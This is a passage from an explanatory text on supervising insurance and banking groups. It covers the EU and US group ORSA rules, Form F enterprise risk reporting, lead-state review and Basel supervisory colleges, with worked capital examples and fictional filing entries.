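The plan works only if the capital is fungible (it can absorb losses elsewhere in the group) and transferable (the assets behind it can move). C's supervisor may object to the dividend, or C's country may restrict payments abroad. The money may also arrive too late. If part of C's 100 consists of shares in A, C has less to move because of double gearing.

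Suppose C's supervisor blocks every transfer. A cautious parent might then exclude C's excess of 40 from the group's capital. The total would fall to 220, still well above 171, but A and B would remain short. The deduction does not solve the problem because the figure of 171 is based on the assumption that capital can reach whichever insurer suffers the losses. If capital cannot move, the three insurers need 240 between them, and each must hold its own part of that.

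Even if capital can move freely within the group, there may not be enough to cover every insurer's needs. If A loses 30 in a stress test and the insurers' needs stay the same, the group still holds 230. But A is now short by 40 and B by 10, and C's excess of 40 cannot cover their combined shortfall of 50.

EIOPA's guidelines address these problems through the record of the group ORSA. The parent has to describe how it considered:

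- the sources of capital in the group and any need for more;
- whether that capital is available, transferable and fungible;
- any planned transfer that would materially affect one of the companies, and its consequences;
- how each company's strategy fits with the group's;
- the risks specific to the group.

The group must cover the same points twice, once for its own estimate of the capital it needs and once for the legal requirements. For business outside the EU, the guidelines call for special attention to whether the group can move capital.

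### Taking the result to the board and reporting it

EIOPA wants the board to direct the assessment, not just receive it. Directors should question how staff identified and measured risks, and whether the assumptions behind the Solvency Capital Requirement suit the company. They then approve capital plans, including alternatives in case conditions are much worse than expected. The company must use the results to manage its capital, plan its business and design products. Before making a major decision, it must also consider how the decision would affect its risks, though this does not always require a complete new ORSA.

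In the example, the board would have to decide what to do about A and B. It could move capital from C, raise new capital, buy more reinsurance or have A and B write less business. The record should contain the chosen plan, the reasons for it, its timing and the challenges directors raised. EIOPA expects the record to be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the assessment.

After the board approves the results, the company gives at least the conclusions to the relevant staff. The parent sends a supervisory report on the group ORSA to the group supervisor, and each insurance subsidiary refers to it in the report to its own supervisor. The supervisors discuss the main findings in the group's college. The group can refer to existing documents instead of rewriting them, and can send supervisors its internal report if that is detailed enough.

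### One document for several companies

A group with twenty insurers could have to produce twenty-one overlapping reports, one for each insurer and one for the group. Article 246 lets the parent carry out the group's and subsidiaries' assessments at the same time and combine them in a single ORSA document, if the group supervisor agrees. The group supervisor must first consult the other members of the college and take due account of their reservations.

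Under EIOPA's guidelines, the parent's application has to contain:

- a list of the insurers that the document would cover, with reasons for the choice;
- a description of how each subsidiary's board takes part in the assessment and approves the outcome;
- an explanation of how the group supervisor could separate each insurer's assessment for its own supervisor;
- any translations that supervisors need, and when they would receive them.

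The document does not have to cover every subsidiary. The parent must send it to all the supervisors concerned at the same time, so that the group supervisor cannot control what the others see.

A single document saves paperwork, but each subsidiary must still meet Article 45, and its supervisor must be able to find the subsidiary's results in the document. Some large groups had hoped to satisfy the rules at group level alone, but EIOPA rejected this, as Insurance Day's *Eiopa tells firms ORSA must be at individual company level* reported.

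### Group assessments under the NAIC manual

Under the NAIC manual, the ORSA in the United States is meant to encourage good risk management in each insurer and to add a group-level view of risk and capital to the existing view of each company. An insurer is exempt if it writes less than $500 million in premiums a year and its group writes less than $1 billion, though a state can require an ORSA in special circumstances. Insurers that are not exempt file a confidential summary report, and groups file theirs with the lead state.

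The summary has three sections: the insurer's framework for managing risk, its assessment of each material risk under normal and stressed conditions, and the group's capital now and over the business plan. The insurer chooses its own definition of solvency, time horizon and method of combining risks, and has to explain them. The group in the example could therefore report a capital need of 171, or 240 if it claimed no diversification benefit. Under the manual, the insurer should report its method and any diversification benefit, but the manual has no direct counterpart to Article 246's requirement to explain the difference between the sum of the individual insurers' legal capital requirements and the group's requirement.

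The manual's guidance on capital is much like EIOPA's. When assessing group capital, insurers should exclude double gearing and transactions within the group, and consider contagion, concentration, the holding company's debt and limits on moving capital. The manual addresses debt more explicitly than EIOPA's group guidelines do.

The two systems also differ in scope. EIOPA requires a group to cover material risks from all its companies, while the NAIC's 2022 draft covers non-insurance businesses that present material risks to the insurer. Boards play a smaller role in the US process. The chief risk officer or another responsible executive signs the report, attesting that the insurer applies the process it describes and that the board or a committee has received a copy. The signature makes one person answerable for the description of the process, but the board may not have discussed the report.

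Most US groups may combine several reports, such as one for their life insurers and another for their property insurers if the two manage risk separately. Under the 2022 draft, an internationally active group with a US group-wide supervisor should file one report for the whole group. The group should also model the capital it needs across countries, track important transactions between affiliates, and run reverse stress tests. The supervisor may ask it for a recovery plan, which sets out how the group could restore its finances after severe stress.

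The American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted the draft's section on international groups to drop its references to individual legal entities. State regulators refused, because a group needs to know how each of its companies manages risk, whether or not it manages risk centrally. The association also argued that liquidity is not a material risk for property and casualty groups. Regulators still expected every insurer to explain how it manages liquidity risk, but softened the wording so that insurers should "assess" rather than "demonstrate" their resilience to a cash shortage. AIG's collapse is a strong argument for keeping liquidity risk in every ORSA.

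### Can a group total hide a weak company?

The worked example shows how a group total can mislead. If the parent divided the 171 among the three insurers in proportion to their needs, A would appear to need only 71 and B only 57. Both would then seem to have plenty of capital, although neither has enough to stand alone.

In the EU, the solo rules largely answer this criticism. A and B must still meet their own capital requirements and carry out their own ORSAs, so their supervisors should see each shortfall whatever the group reports. Even if the group produces a single ORSA document, the parent must keep each insurer's results identifiable. US insurers also have their own capital requirements. Their groups may run stress tests at group level alone, but a state can ask them to break down the results by insurer.

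The criticism is stronger for companies without capital requirements. A shortfall in an unregulated affiliate would not appear in any solo report, so the group ORSA may be the only place a supervisor could find it. EIOPA's guidelines require the parent to include the affiliate's material risks, but they do not require a separate capital figure for each such company.

Solo reports also cannot show whether A and B would receive help from C in a crisis. A parent that counts C's excess as available to them is predicting that C's supervisor would allow the transfer. State supervisors restricted such transfers at AIG in 2008. A group ORSA is more informative if the parent calculates the group's position both with and without transfers. EIOPA requires groups to assess transferability but lets them choose whether to do both calculations.

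### Do subsidiaries' boards only sign what the parent wrote?

In a centralised group, the parent's staff may build the models, choose the scenarios and write the report before a subsidiary's directors see it. The parent usually appoints those directors and can replace them, so their approval may add little to the parent's own view.

EIOPA requires a group applying to use a single document to describe how the boards are involved, and it requires every insurer to keep a record of how its board challenged the assessment. These safeguards make it harder to leave a board out altogether. But the parent writes the application, and minutes can include questions that had no effect on the assessment.

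The parent wants to treat Insurer C's excess capital as support for A and B, but C's policyholders would be safer if the money stayed in C. If C's directors approve the plan without asking how much capital C would need after a bad year of its own, the record may satisfy the guidelines without protecting C's policyholders. A record showing that the directors had changed an assumption or limited how much capital could leave C would be better evidence of their independence.

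Central drafting has advantages. A small subsidiary may lack the staff to model its risks well, and its directors depend on the parent for information about risks elsewhere in the group. Common methods also help supervisors compare subsidiaries. A supervisor can reasonably accept a report the parent wrote, as long as it also questions the subsidiary's directors in person about the risks and the planned transfers.

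### How much should supervisors prescribe?

Insurers have long worried that detailed rules would reduce their own assessment to form-filling. An advisory group of insurance stakeholders told EIOPA that mixing the ORSA with regulatory requirements would make it less useful to managers. During the 2014 consultation, others complained that the draft guidelines went beyond the law and would burden smaller insurers. EIOPA replied that the guidelines clarified what the law already required, and that simple stress tests could be enough for a simple business.

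EIOPA now plans to cut some of its guidelines. Its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covers 13 sets, including the one on the ORSA. Hadjistyllis (2026), writing for Europe's actuarial associations in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, puts the proposed deletions at about 83 of 294 guidelines. EIOPA considers some of these unnecessary because insurers already follow the practice they describe, but Hadjistyllis warns that insurers may follow it consistently only because the guidelines exist.

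Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, supports simplification in its *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), but points out that deleting a guideline saves little work if the legal duty behind it remains. It also wants the shorter text to keep the ORSA's link to strategic decisions clear. For groups, the effect would depend on which guidelines are deleted. Article 246 itself contains the main conditions for a single document and the duty to explain the capital gap, but much of the detail on unregulated companies, foreign subsidiaries and the movement of capital comes from the guidelines. The revised guidelines take effect on 30 January 2027.

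## What must the controlling company report in the United States, and which state reads it?

In the United States, the ORSA is only one of the documents that help supervisors understand a whole group. Smaller groups don't file one, and a larger group's ORSA may leave out companies near the top of the chain of control. The yearly enterprise risk report, Form F, has no size threshold and is filed by the person or company at the top of that chain.

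### Who files Form F

Under the NAIC model act, insurers that belong to a group register with the state, and the ultimate controlling person of each registered insurer files Form F with the lead state every year. Failing to file on time violates the act. Anyone who applies to buy control of an insurer must agree to file Form F for as long as they have control. The buyer must also acknowledge that it and the subsidiaries it controls in the group will give the commissioner any information needed to evaluate enterprise risk.

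States took several years to adopt the duty. Carrier Management (2013) counted eleven states that had adopted it with effect from July 2013. Adopting it became a condition of NAIC accreditation in January 2016. For accreditation, the NAIC periodically reviews whether a state's insurance department meets common standards. States have a strong reason to stay accredited because other states rely on an accredited department's work.

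Some details vary by state. New York's version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets a 30 April deadline and also requires a holding company that controls an insurer to adopt a formal enterprise risk management function.

### What counts as enterprise risk

An enterprise risk is any activity, circumstance, event or series of events that involves an affiliate of the insurer and is likely to do material harm if not remedied promptly. The harm can be to the financial condition or liquidity of the insurer or of the group as a whole. A storm that damages the property of an insurer's customers is not an enterprise risk by itself, because it involves no affiliate, but it could become one if a sister company had reinsured the losses and could not pay.

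The act gives two examples. The first is anything that would reduce the insurer's risk-based capital to the "company action level", at which the insurer must give its supervisor a recovery plan. Risk-based capital is the US formula for how much capital an insurer needs given its size and risks. The second is anything that would put the insurer in "hazardous financial condition", a legal finding that lets a state order corrective measures.

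A cash shortage like AIG's would meet the definition even if the group's assets still exceeded its debts. A shortage that threatened only the parent would also count, since harm to the group is enough.

### The ten subjects on the form

NAIC's *Form F Enterprise Risk Report* (2011) lists ten subjects that could produce enterprise risk.

| Subject | Why a supervisor would want to know |
|---|---|
| Material developments in strategy, internal audit findings, compliance or risk management | Auditors may have found a weakness in an affiliate that no insurance examiner visits |
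| Insurers bought or sold, and companies moved within the group | The move may change which companies depend on one another |
| Changes in shareholders involving 10 percent or more of the votes | A new owner may be a presumed controller |
| Investigations, regulatory activity or litigation that may significantly affect the group | A large fine in one company can use up cash that others need |
| The group's business plan and its strategies for the next 12 months | Rapid growth or a new business can create risks that last year's accounts do not show |
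| Material concerns that a supervisory college raised in the past year | The lead state gets a written record of them from the group |
| Capital resources and material patterns of distribution | The answer shows which companies pay dividends and which rely on them |
| Rating downgrades, and talks with rating agencies that may lead to one | A downgrade can trigger demands for collateral, as it did at AIG |
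| Guarantees by the parent or other companies, and where the cash would come from | AIG's parent had guaranteed its derivatives unit and could not raise the money |
| Anything else that senior management believes could harm the group | The other nine subjects may miss something |

Filers can leave out of Form F any information that already appears in Form B, the insurer's annual registration statement. Form B covers the group's ownership and members, and the insurer's own dealings with its affiliates, such as loans, guarantees, reinsurance and service contracts. Transactions worth 0.5 percent or less of the insurer's assets normally do not count as material, so they need not appear in Form B. For example, an insurer with $10 billion in assets could normally leave out a $50 million loan to a sister company. Form B's list of transactions also leaves out agreements between affiliates that don't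 involve the insurer, so Form F may be the only filing that describes them.

A company can attach its latest filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it identifies which of the ten subjects the filing covers. Foreign companies can do the same with their audited accounts.

### "To the best of its knowledge and belief"

The filer provides the information "to the best of its knowledge and belief". It therefore may not hide a risk it knows about, but it does not have to guarantee that the list is complete. Managers who misunderstood their own risks, as AIG's did, could have signed Form F honestly and left out the group's most important risk. New York partly addresses this by requiring a formal risk management function, which makes a company less likely to overlook its own risks.

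A filer that reports nothing under any of the ten subjects must affirm that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, it has not identified any enterprise risk that it would have to disclose. A supervisor who later finds an old memo about such a risk can compare it with this statement. But a company that has hardly looked for risks can truthfully say that it has identified none.

### A useful entry and an empty one

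The two entries below are fictional. Both come from a holding company that owns two insurers and an unregulated finance company, and both answer the question about guarantees. The first would help a supervisor:

> The parent guarantees a $200 million bank loan to our finance company. The bank can demand repayment if the parent's credit rating falls by one notch, and a rating agency told us in February that it is considering a downgrade. We would pay with $60 million of the parent's cash, a $90 million credit line and $50 million in dividends from the two insurers. The lender could cancel the credit line after the same downgrade. We are negotiating to remove that term and expect an answer by June.

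The second would not:

> The parent has issued guarantees in the ordinary course of business. Management monitors these exposures and believes the group has adequate liquidity. Our annual report has more information.

With the first entry, an analyst can check the plan and knows what to ask in June. The three sources add up to exactly $200 million, so if the lender cancels the credit line, the parent will be $90 million short. A quarter of the money would come from the insurers, which gives their supervisors a direct interest in the finance company's loan.

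The second entry may be entirely true, but it leaves out the amount, the trigger and the source of cash. It also doesn't meet the form's requirements, because a filer that relies on its annual report has to say which parts answer the question.

### Why many filings disappoint supervisors

Many real filings have resembled the second entry. In a survey of states, 86 percent rated Form F reports "somewhat effective" or "ineffective", according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Practical Considerations in Completing and Using Form F Effectively and Efficiently* (2018), slides for a webinar whose presenters included an NAIC manager. The figure combines the two ratings, so it does not show how many states chose "ineffective". The presenters noted that filers often cite public information and report only the risks they believe they have not mitigated.

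The legal wording may contribute to this. The act defines enterprise risk as something "likely" to cause material harm, while the report must identify risks that "could" pose enterprise risk. A company that follows the narrower wording can leave out a guarantee because it thinks a demand for payment is unlikely. Supervisors still want the guarantee reported, since they may judge the likelihood differently.

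The NAIC responded with a chart comparing Form F with the ORSA and a guide to completing the form, and a working group adopted the guide in 2018. The guide, which is advisory, gives examples of useful information and cautions companies against stating that they have identified no enterprise risks. This advice should produce fuller reports, but it could also lead a simple group with no real enterprise risk to invent something to report. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether filings have improved, because Form F is confidential.

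### What the ORSA and the group capital calculation add

The ultimate controlling person also files a group capital calculation every year unless it is exempt. Form F, the ORSA summary and the capital calculation cover some of the same companies but serve different purposes.

| | Form F | Group ORSA summary | Group capital calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Ultimate controlling person | Insurer or group above the premium thresholds | Ultimate controlling person, or a lower company if the lead state allows |
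| Main content | Information on ten subjects | The group's own view of its risk management, risks under stress and capital | Capital held and required, added up across the affiliates |
| Main weakness | No standard calculations or stress tests | May not reach the top of the group | Reveals little about cash or recent events |
| Exemptions | By waiver | For smaller insurers and groups | For some single-state, federally supervised, foreign and small groups |

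The capital calculation gives supervisors a figure that depends less on the group's own judgement. In the earlier example, the group's ORSA compared capital of 260 with a need of 171. If the legal requirements matched the three insurers' separate needs, the capital calculation would compare 260 with a requirement of 240. Comparing the two results shows an analyst how much of the apparent surplus depends on the assumption about diversification.

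Form F could reveal that a bank could demand $200 million after a downgrade, which neither figure would show. The largest insurers, those that meet at least one of the size criteria for a liquidity stress test, also file the results of that test. The lead state can include or exclude an insurer after consulting an NAIC task force.

### Who is exempt from the capital calculation

A group does not have to file the calculation if it has only one insurer, which writes business only in its home state and takes on none from other insurers. A group is also exempt if the Federal Reserve already requires a similar calculation and can share the result with the lead state.

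Many foreign groups are exempt from the calculation because of agreements the United States signed with the EU in 2017 and the United Kingdom in 2018. Under these agreements, European and British supervisors leave worldwide supervision of a US group to its US supervisor. In return, the states generally do not require the calculation from groups whose own supervisors accept the US approach. The lead state can still require one for a foreign group's US operations if it considers this necessary to monitor solvency or keep the insurance market competitive.

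The lead state can excuse other groups after they have filed at least once. Under NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Model Regulation with Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2021), such a group must:

- write less than $1 billion in premiums a year;
- have no foreign insurers, and no bank or other financial company with its own capital rules;
- attest that dealings between its insurers and other companies have not changed materially since the last filing;
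- have no non-insurance company that poses a material financial risk to the insurer's ability to pay policyholders.

The lead state can demand the calculation again if any insurer in the group gets into trouble. Requiring a first filing before granting the exemption makes sense because it gives the supervisor some evidence that the other companies are harmless.

The calculation became an accreditation requirement on 1 January 2026, and analysts then asked the NAIC what they were required to do with it. The NAIC's *Financial Analysis Solvency Tools (E) Working Group Exposure Drafts* (2026), which were open for comment until 31 August, would require the lead state to review each filing every year and include its findings in its written analysis of the group. A more detailed five-step review would remain optional.

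### Does Form F repeat the ORSA?

Rodgers complained about duplication on behalf of mutual insurers. Many companies also find Form F hard to complete and are unsure how it relates to their other reports, according to the announcement of the American Academy of Actuaries' webinar *Practical Considerations in Completing and Using Form F Efficiently and Effectively* (2018).

Companies can avoid duplication by referring to other filings. TALHI's *Form F Talking Points*, from an association of Texas life and health insurers, explains that a filer can refer to its Form B, its ORSA or another filing, and that regulators want material details that the public cannot easily find. Under the NAIC's guide, a company may also ask for a waiver, for example if its group's ORSA starts at the ultimate controlling person and covers all enterprise risks, or if the group is limited in size and has a simple structure.

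The webinar used three hypothetical companies to show where the complaint is justified. The first is a small insurer that is exempt from the ORSA, so Form F is the supervisor's only report on its material risks. The second is a larger group that files both reports with the same supervisor, covering the same companies, so Form F adds little and a waiver may make sense. The third is an international group whose ORSA covers only its insurance business. A company higher in the group files its Form F, which may describe companies that the ORSA leaves out.

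The complaint is therefore strongest for groups like the second, and waivers can resolve most of it. For the third, removing Form F would leave a gap in reporting on non-insurance affiliates, which were the source of AIG's worst losses. Small insurers are a harder case because they may have few affiliates to report on, but if a small insurer's owner also runs a failing business, the supervisor has no ORSA in which to spot the problem.

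### How states choose the lead state

If a group has insurers with legal homes in different states, the insurance regulators of those states choose the lead state. A majority must agree, but in practice they usually reach a consensus. NAIC lists five factors:

- which state has the largest share by direct premiums;
- where the top insurer in the group has its legal home;
- where the group has its main or largest offices;
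- which department has knowledge of the particular type of business;
- how the group's affiliates deal with and reinsure one another.

The factors have no fixed weights and can favour different states. A group might write most of its premiums through a Texas insurer, have its top insurer in Delaware and run both from New York. The regulators would then have to decide which department could do the job best. The NAIC's 2022 draft handbook chapters on group supervision also listed accreditation as a condition for a lead state.

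Some states write this process into law by reference. Wisconsin's rules define the lead state as the one that state insurance regulators determine under the procedures in the NAIC's handbook. This keeps the procedure the same across states and lets the NAIC update it without each state having to change its law. It also lets regulators, acting through their own association, change how a legal term works.

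The choice of a single lead state closes the gap that existed at AIG, where no state reviewed all the insurers together.

### What the lead state analyses

The current rules are in NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026). The lead state must first understand the group's structure, including its non-insurance companies. It then assesses nine kinds of risk: credit, legal, liquidity, market, operational, pricing and underwriting, reputational, reserving and strategic. Reserving risk is the chance that an insurer has set aside too little for claims. The lead state also assesses the group's governance and risk management.

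The lead state's analysts review Form F together with Form B and use the group's ORSA and other filings. HSF Kramer's *NAIC Group Updates Financial Analysis Tools* (2022) reported that the NAIC amended its guidance late in 2022 to make the lead state the primary reviewer of Form F and of the group's annual governance disclosure. The NAIC also told analysts to focus particularly on investments in related parties.

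If the documents leave questions unanswered, the lead state can meet the group's management or carry out a targeted examination. It records its results in a Group Profile Summary and shares this with the other states by 31 October. If a New York company files Form F in April, other states may therefore not see the lead state's conclusions for six months, though under the handbook the lead state should pass on concerns about a particular insurer without delay.

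The quality of the analysis depends on the staff. The handbook's national pay guidelines range from $58,000 to $95,000 for a financial analyst and from $77,000 to $123,000 for a senior analyst, who handles more complex insurers. States can adjust these figures for local costs and specialist skills, and can hire contractors. If a contractor does the main supervisory review, a qualified employee must also review the group summary. A state department that leads the supervision of a very large group could lack the capacity to do it well, as the OTS did at AIG.

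In November 2025 an NAIC committee asked for better guidance on cyber risk after investigations of attacks on insurance groups, according to NAIC's *Financial Analysis Solvency Tools (E) Working Group* (2026). Form F has no separate heading for cyber risk, but the resulting draft would have lead states use it, together with the ORSA and the governance disclosure, to look for weak points that several companies share, such as one internal system or an outside cloud provider. The draft lists vague disclosures and repeated incidents as warning signs. Analysts could apply the guidance without any change to Form F, but they would still depend on groups to describe those shared systems.

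### What the other states do

The other states should obtain the lead state's analysis and rely on it where appropriate. Each must still decide how the group affects the insurers legally based there, and update its summary of each insurer by 31 December. The handbook encourages these states to tell the lead state about material risks it may not know of.

Becoming the lead state does not change any state's legal authority. Most of the strongest powers stay with each insurer's home state. A buyer seeks approval from the home state of every insurer it wants to control. An insurer also notifies its home state before a material transaction with an affiliate, and needs that state's approval to pay an unusually large dividend. Even if the lead state concludes that a parent is taking too much money out of its subsidiaries, only each subsidiary's home state can refuse that subsidiary's dividend.

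The NAIC chapters proposed in 2022 described deference to the lead state as best practice in virtually all cases. Other states would generally send questions about the parent through the lead state and notify it before taking action against an insurer in the group. This spares the parent from answering the same question several times, but a concern that the lead state considers minor may go no further.

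States have two protections against this. A home state can still examine its own insurer and act on what it finds. The NAIC also has a Financial Analysis Working Group, made up of state regulators, which identifies nationally significant insurers that may be in financial trouble and checks whether the responsible state is doing enough. The group provides a form of peer review, but the states still decide whether to act.

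### Companies the lead state cannot direct

A commissioner can examine an insurer's affiliates, including the parent and unregulated companies, but this power does not extend to running them or setting their capital. The main measures the handbook describes for dealing with a problem apply to the insurer. A department can require extra reports or a corrective plan, or restrict or revoke the insurer's licence.

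The lead state has no authority over the group's banks, utilities or securities firms, so it has to plan how it will communicate with their regulators if a serious problem appears. If those regulators do not share what they know, the lead state may have to rely on public accounts and the parent's answers.

A state that acts as group-wide supervisor of an internationally active group can also request information from any member and coordinate measures to reduce enterprise risk. But it can compel those measures only through the authorities of the places where the companies are legally based.

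### One concern, from a local examiner to the lead state and back

The fictional group with the $200 million guarantee has one insurer in Ohio, the lead state, and another in Oregon. The finance company collects premiums for both. During a routine examination, an Oregon examiner finds that the finance company has held $12 million of the Oregon insurer's premiums for two quarters. Under the NAIC's model regulation, agreements of this kind should require settlement at least every quarter.

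The insurer has $3 billion in assets. Even if the overdue money counted as a loan to an affiliate, it would be below the 0.5 percent limit of $15 million, so the insurer could have left it out of its registration statement. The examiner records the finding in a summary memorandum and discusses it with Oregon's financial analyst at the end of the examination. The analyst adds it to the insurer's profile and tells Ohio.

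Oregon could take this for a billing problem. Ohio's analyst has also read the group's Form F and knows that the finance company owes a bank $200 million, that a downgrade could make the loan due, and that the parent's plan to repay it has a weak point. She checks the Ohio insurer and finds another $20 million overdue. The finance company may be using the insurers' premiums to pay its own bills.

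Ohio asks the parent for the finance company's cash forecast and arranges a targeted examination. It adds the problem to the group summary as a credit and liquidity risk, and sends Oregon its findings at once. Oregon can then require its insurer to collect the $12 million and can refuse any unusually large dividend to the parent.

The two states need to agree on timing. If both demand their money on the same day, the finance company may default and the bank may call on the parent's guarantee. If they wait, more premiums may disappear. At AIG, state supervisors faced a similar conflict between protecting policyholders and leaving the parent enough cash. Ohio cannot overrule Oregon if Oregon acts first, and neither state can make the bank change the terms of its loan.

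## How does a supervisory college work?

When a group operates in several countries, its supervisors coordinate through a supervisory college. Each college covers one group, so two banks with subsidiaries in the same twelve countries have two colleges. The supervisors in a college work under different laws and may not be free to share what they know with one another. By contrast, Ohio and Oregon base their insurance laws on the same models, and their regulators belong to the same association.

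A supervisory college is a set of ongoing relationships among supervisors, not an institution. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, defines it to cover any contact between them, including letters and emails. Many of these relationships are decades old, but supervisors formalized them as colleges mostly in the years just before the 2008 crisis and after it, according to the Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), which revised its *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges* (2010).

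In 2026 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision combined its separate guidance documents into a single set. Its consultation paper, *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), says this cut the volume by about 75 percent without adding new expectations, so the chapter on colleges closely follows the 2014 text. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in November 2026. The guidelines have no legal force, and each country decides how to bring them into its own rules.

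### Who convenes the college and who gets a seat

The home supervisor convenes the college and designs it, in discussion with the host supervisors and the bank where appropriate. The home supervisor should consider every host supervisor of a relevant subsidiary or a significant branch, but does not have to invite them all. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes three structures for a college.

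| Structure | Who takes part | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Single college | All members together | A few supervisors, each with a material role |
| Core and universal college | A few supervisors of the main risk-taking companies in the core; a wider set in the universal college | A bank active in many countries |
| Variable structures | Different combinations of supervisors for a region, a business line or a type of risk | A bank with issues that concern only some of its supervisors |

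A core college can consist of just two supervisors, and even a universal college may leave some hosts out. The guidelines favour small numbers because members may share less as a college grows. A supervisor who would tell three colleagues that she distrusts a bank's managers may not say so in front of thirty people, some of them strangers. But splitting a college into small groups can cause members to miss connections between risks. If one group discusses the bank's trading and another its funding, nobody may notice that a trading loss would cut off the funding. The home supervisor should therefore keep all members informed about the smaller groups and let them comment on topics discussed at meetings they don't attend.

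The home supervisor chooses host supervisors for the core college mainly by how important the company they supervise is to the bank. A host may qualify because its country accounts for a large share of the bank's risk-weighted assets (assets weighted by their riskiness) or because local activities pose a material risk to the bank. It may also qualify because the bank manages a whole region or its central risk controls from there, even if the local balance sheet is small.

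The home supervisor should also consider the bank's importance to the host country, including its market share, its role in the financial infrastructure, and whether the host treats it as a domestic systemically important bank (one whose failure would seriously harm that country's economy). The home supervisor may invite other authorities when they would help, such as the insurance supervisor if the bank owns a large insurer.

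### A subsidiary that is small for its group but large for its host

A subsidiary can be a small part of its group but important to its host country. Suppose a banking group has €1,000 billion in assets, and one of its subsidiaries has €20 billion in a country whose banks have €50 billion altogether. The subsidiary holds 2 percent of the group's assets but 40 percent of the host country's bank assets.

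If the subsidiary failed, the parent would lose the €2 billion it had invested, about 3 percent of the group's capital, and possibly more if it had also lent to the subsidiary or guaranteed its debts. The host country could lose the bank that handles two fifths of its banking business. The subsidiary could also get into trouble because of its parent, so the host supervisor needs information about the parent much more than the home supervisor needs information about the subsidiary.

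The home supervisor may still leave the host out of the core college. The core needs to stay small so that its members can discuss capital and liquidity plans frankly, and the subsidiary has little effect on the group's solvency. The group may also have fifteen other subsidiaries of similar size. If several of them are large in their own countries, admitting one host for that reason would make it hard to refuse the others.

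The guidelines do not settle the question in the host's favour, but they advise the home supervisor to:

- take the subsidiary's 40 percent market share into account, and consider including the host somewhere in the college;
- be open about the criteria for membership, and explain the reason for an exclusion if the host asks;
- consider a bilateral arrangement or thematic workshops if the host stays outside the college altogether;
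- promptly tell college members about decisions in the core that may affect them.

Giving the host supervisor a seat in the universal college and regular calls with the home supervisor would satisfy most of this advice. The host would then know the bank's general risk profile but might not see what it most needs, the parent's plan for a cash shortage. The host has no right to a seat in the core college and nobody to appeal to if it is refused one.

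The host supervisor does have some bargaining power. If it cannot judge whether the parent is sound, it can require the subsidiary to keep more capital and cash locally to protect them from the parent's problems. That makes the group's capital harder to move, which gives the home supervisor a reason to share more information than the guidelines require.

### What members exchange, and on what terms

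Members exchange risk assessments, findings from important reviews, stress-test results, and information on capital and liquidity. They also share their supervision plans, the bank's organisation chart and strategy, notable audit findings, and any action against one of its companies that could affect the rest of the group. The universal college usually gets the more general material.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision surveyed supervisors in 2011 and 2012 about what worked well. At least one home supervisor sent hosts a quarterly newsletter about the bank's finances, strategy and recent audits. Some colleges held discussions on a single topic, such as money laundering. Several used their first meeting to explain how each supervisor assesses risk. These explanations matter because two supervisors can rate a bank's risk as "medium" and mean different things.

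A leak of this information could move markets or start a run on the bank, so members need confidentiality agreements. These are usually memoranda of understanding between two supervisors. A college of ten would need 45 memoranda to cover every pair. A single agreement for the whole college can cover any pairs that don't have one.

The 2014 principles set out what such an agreement should contain. The supervisor that receives information should:

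- use it only for lawful supervisory purposes, and bind its staff to secrecy;
- consult the supervisor that supplied it, and seek its agreement, before passing it to anyone else, including another supervisor;
- tell the supplier promptly if a law forces it to disclose the information, and protect it as far as the law allows.

The agreement should also cover inspections. The home supervisor tells the host supervisor before inspecting a subsidiary in the host's country, and the host should allow the inspection and may join it.

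These agreements are statements of intent and are not necessarily legally binding. They cannot override national privacy or secrecy laws, so each supervisor should tell the others which restrictions apply to it. Before signing, supervisors check whether the other country's law protects information as well as their own does and whether the other authority can keep its commitments in practice, including whether it is politically and judicially credible. The principles also warn against drafting the agreements too tightly, because a detailed list of what members may share can stop them from sharing something nobody anticipated.

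The bank must also be able to move information between countries. Under the principles, a bank should not operate in a country that blocks the data its parent needs to manage the group's risks worldwide.

### From one meeting to the next

The core college of a very large bank should meet in person, or partly in person, at least once a year. The home supervisor circulates the agenda, papers and list of attendees in advance, so that each member can send someone who is senior enough and knows the bank. Managers from the bank may attend some meetings to present its strategy and financial outlook.

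Much of a college's work is a joint risk assessment. The home supervisor sets a timetable, and each host assesses the bank's companies in its country. The home supervisor considers these assessments when it assesses the bank as a whole, and the hosts use its analysis of the systems and decisions that the bank controls centrally. The members then compare results and discuss the bank's plans for capital and liquidity under stress. They should also ask whether the management actions in those plans are credible.

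Such a comparison can reveal problems that no member could see alone. Suppose a host supervisor reports that the local subsidiary plans to borrow dollars from its parent in a crisis. The home supervisor has read the parent's plan, which relies on drawing dollars from that subsidiary. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but the group has no spare dollars.

After the discussion, the college agrees on what to tell the bank. The home supervisor speaks to the parent, and each host speaks to the local companies. Their messages should be as consistent and timely as possible. Otherwise, one supervisor might tell the parent that its controls are adequate while another tells a subsidiary the opposite. The home supervisor also coordinates the college's requests for information so that the bank does not have to answer the same question repeatedly. If local managers cannot give a host the information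 it needs about the wider group, the host should ask the home supervisor.

Between meetings, members hold calls about particular problems, exchange documents through secure websites and carry out the tasks they agreed on. Two supervisors may inspect one business together, or divide the review of a model that the bank uses to calculate its capital. The home supervisor records the action points, keeps the contact list current and follows up on joint assessments, but the guidelines give it no power to make a member do its share of the work.

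### Members advise one another, but each decides alone

National supervisors, rather than the college, generally make the decisions. A supervisor that lets another member do part of its work remains responsible for the result. If all the members agree that a bank needs more capital, the home supervisor still has to raise the requirement for the group under its own law, and each host has to do the same for its local subsidiary. The other members cannot outvote a host that disagrees.

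This limit exists because a host supervisor answers to its own country's legislature and courts, and local depositors and taxpayers may bear the cost if a subsidiary fails. Few countries would let foreign officials decide how much protection those people get. The drawback is that a college can correctly identify a problem and still not act on it, because the member with the power to act is not convinced.

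### Joint decisions in the European Union

For some matters, EU law goes further and requires the supervisors of a group's companies to try to reach a joint decision within a fixed time. If they reach one, it binds them.

| Matter | Legal basis | Time limit | If the supervisors cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
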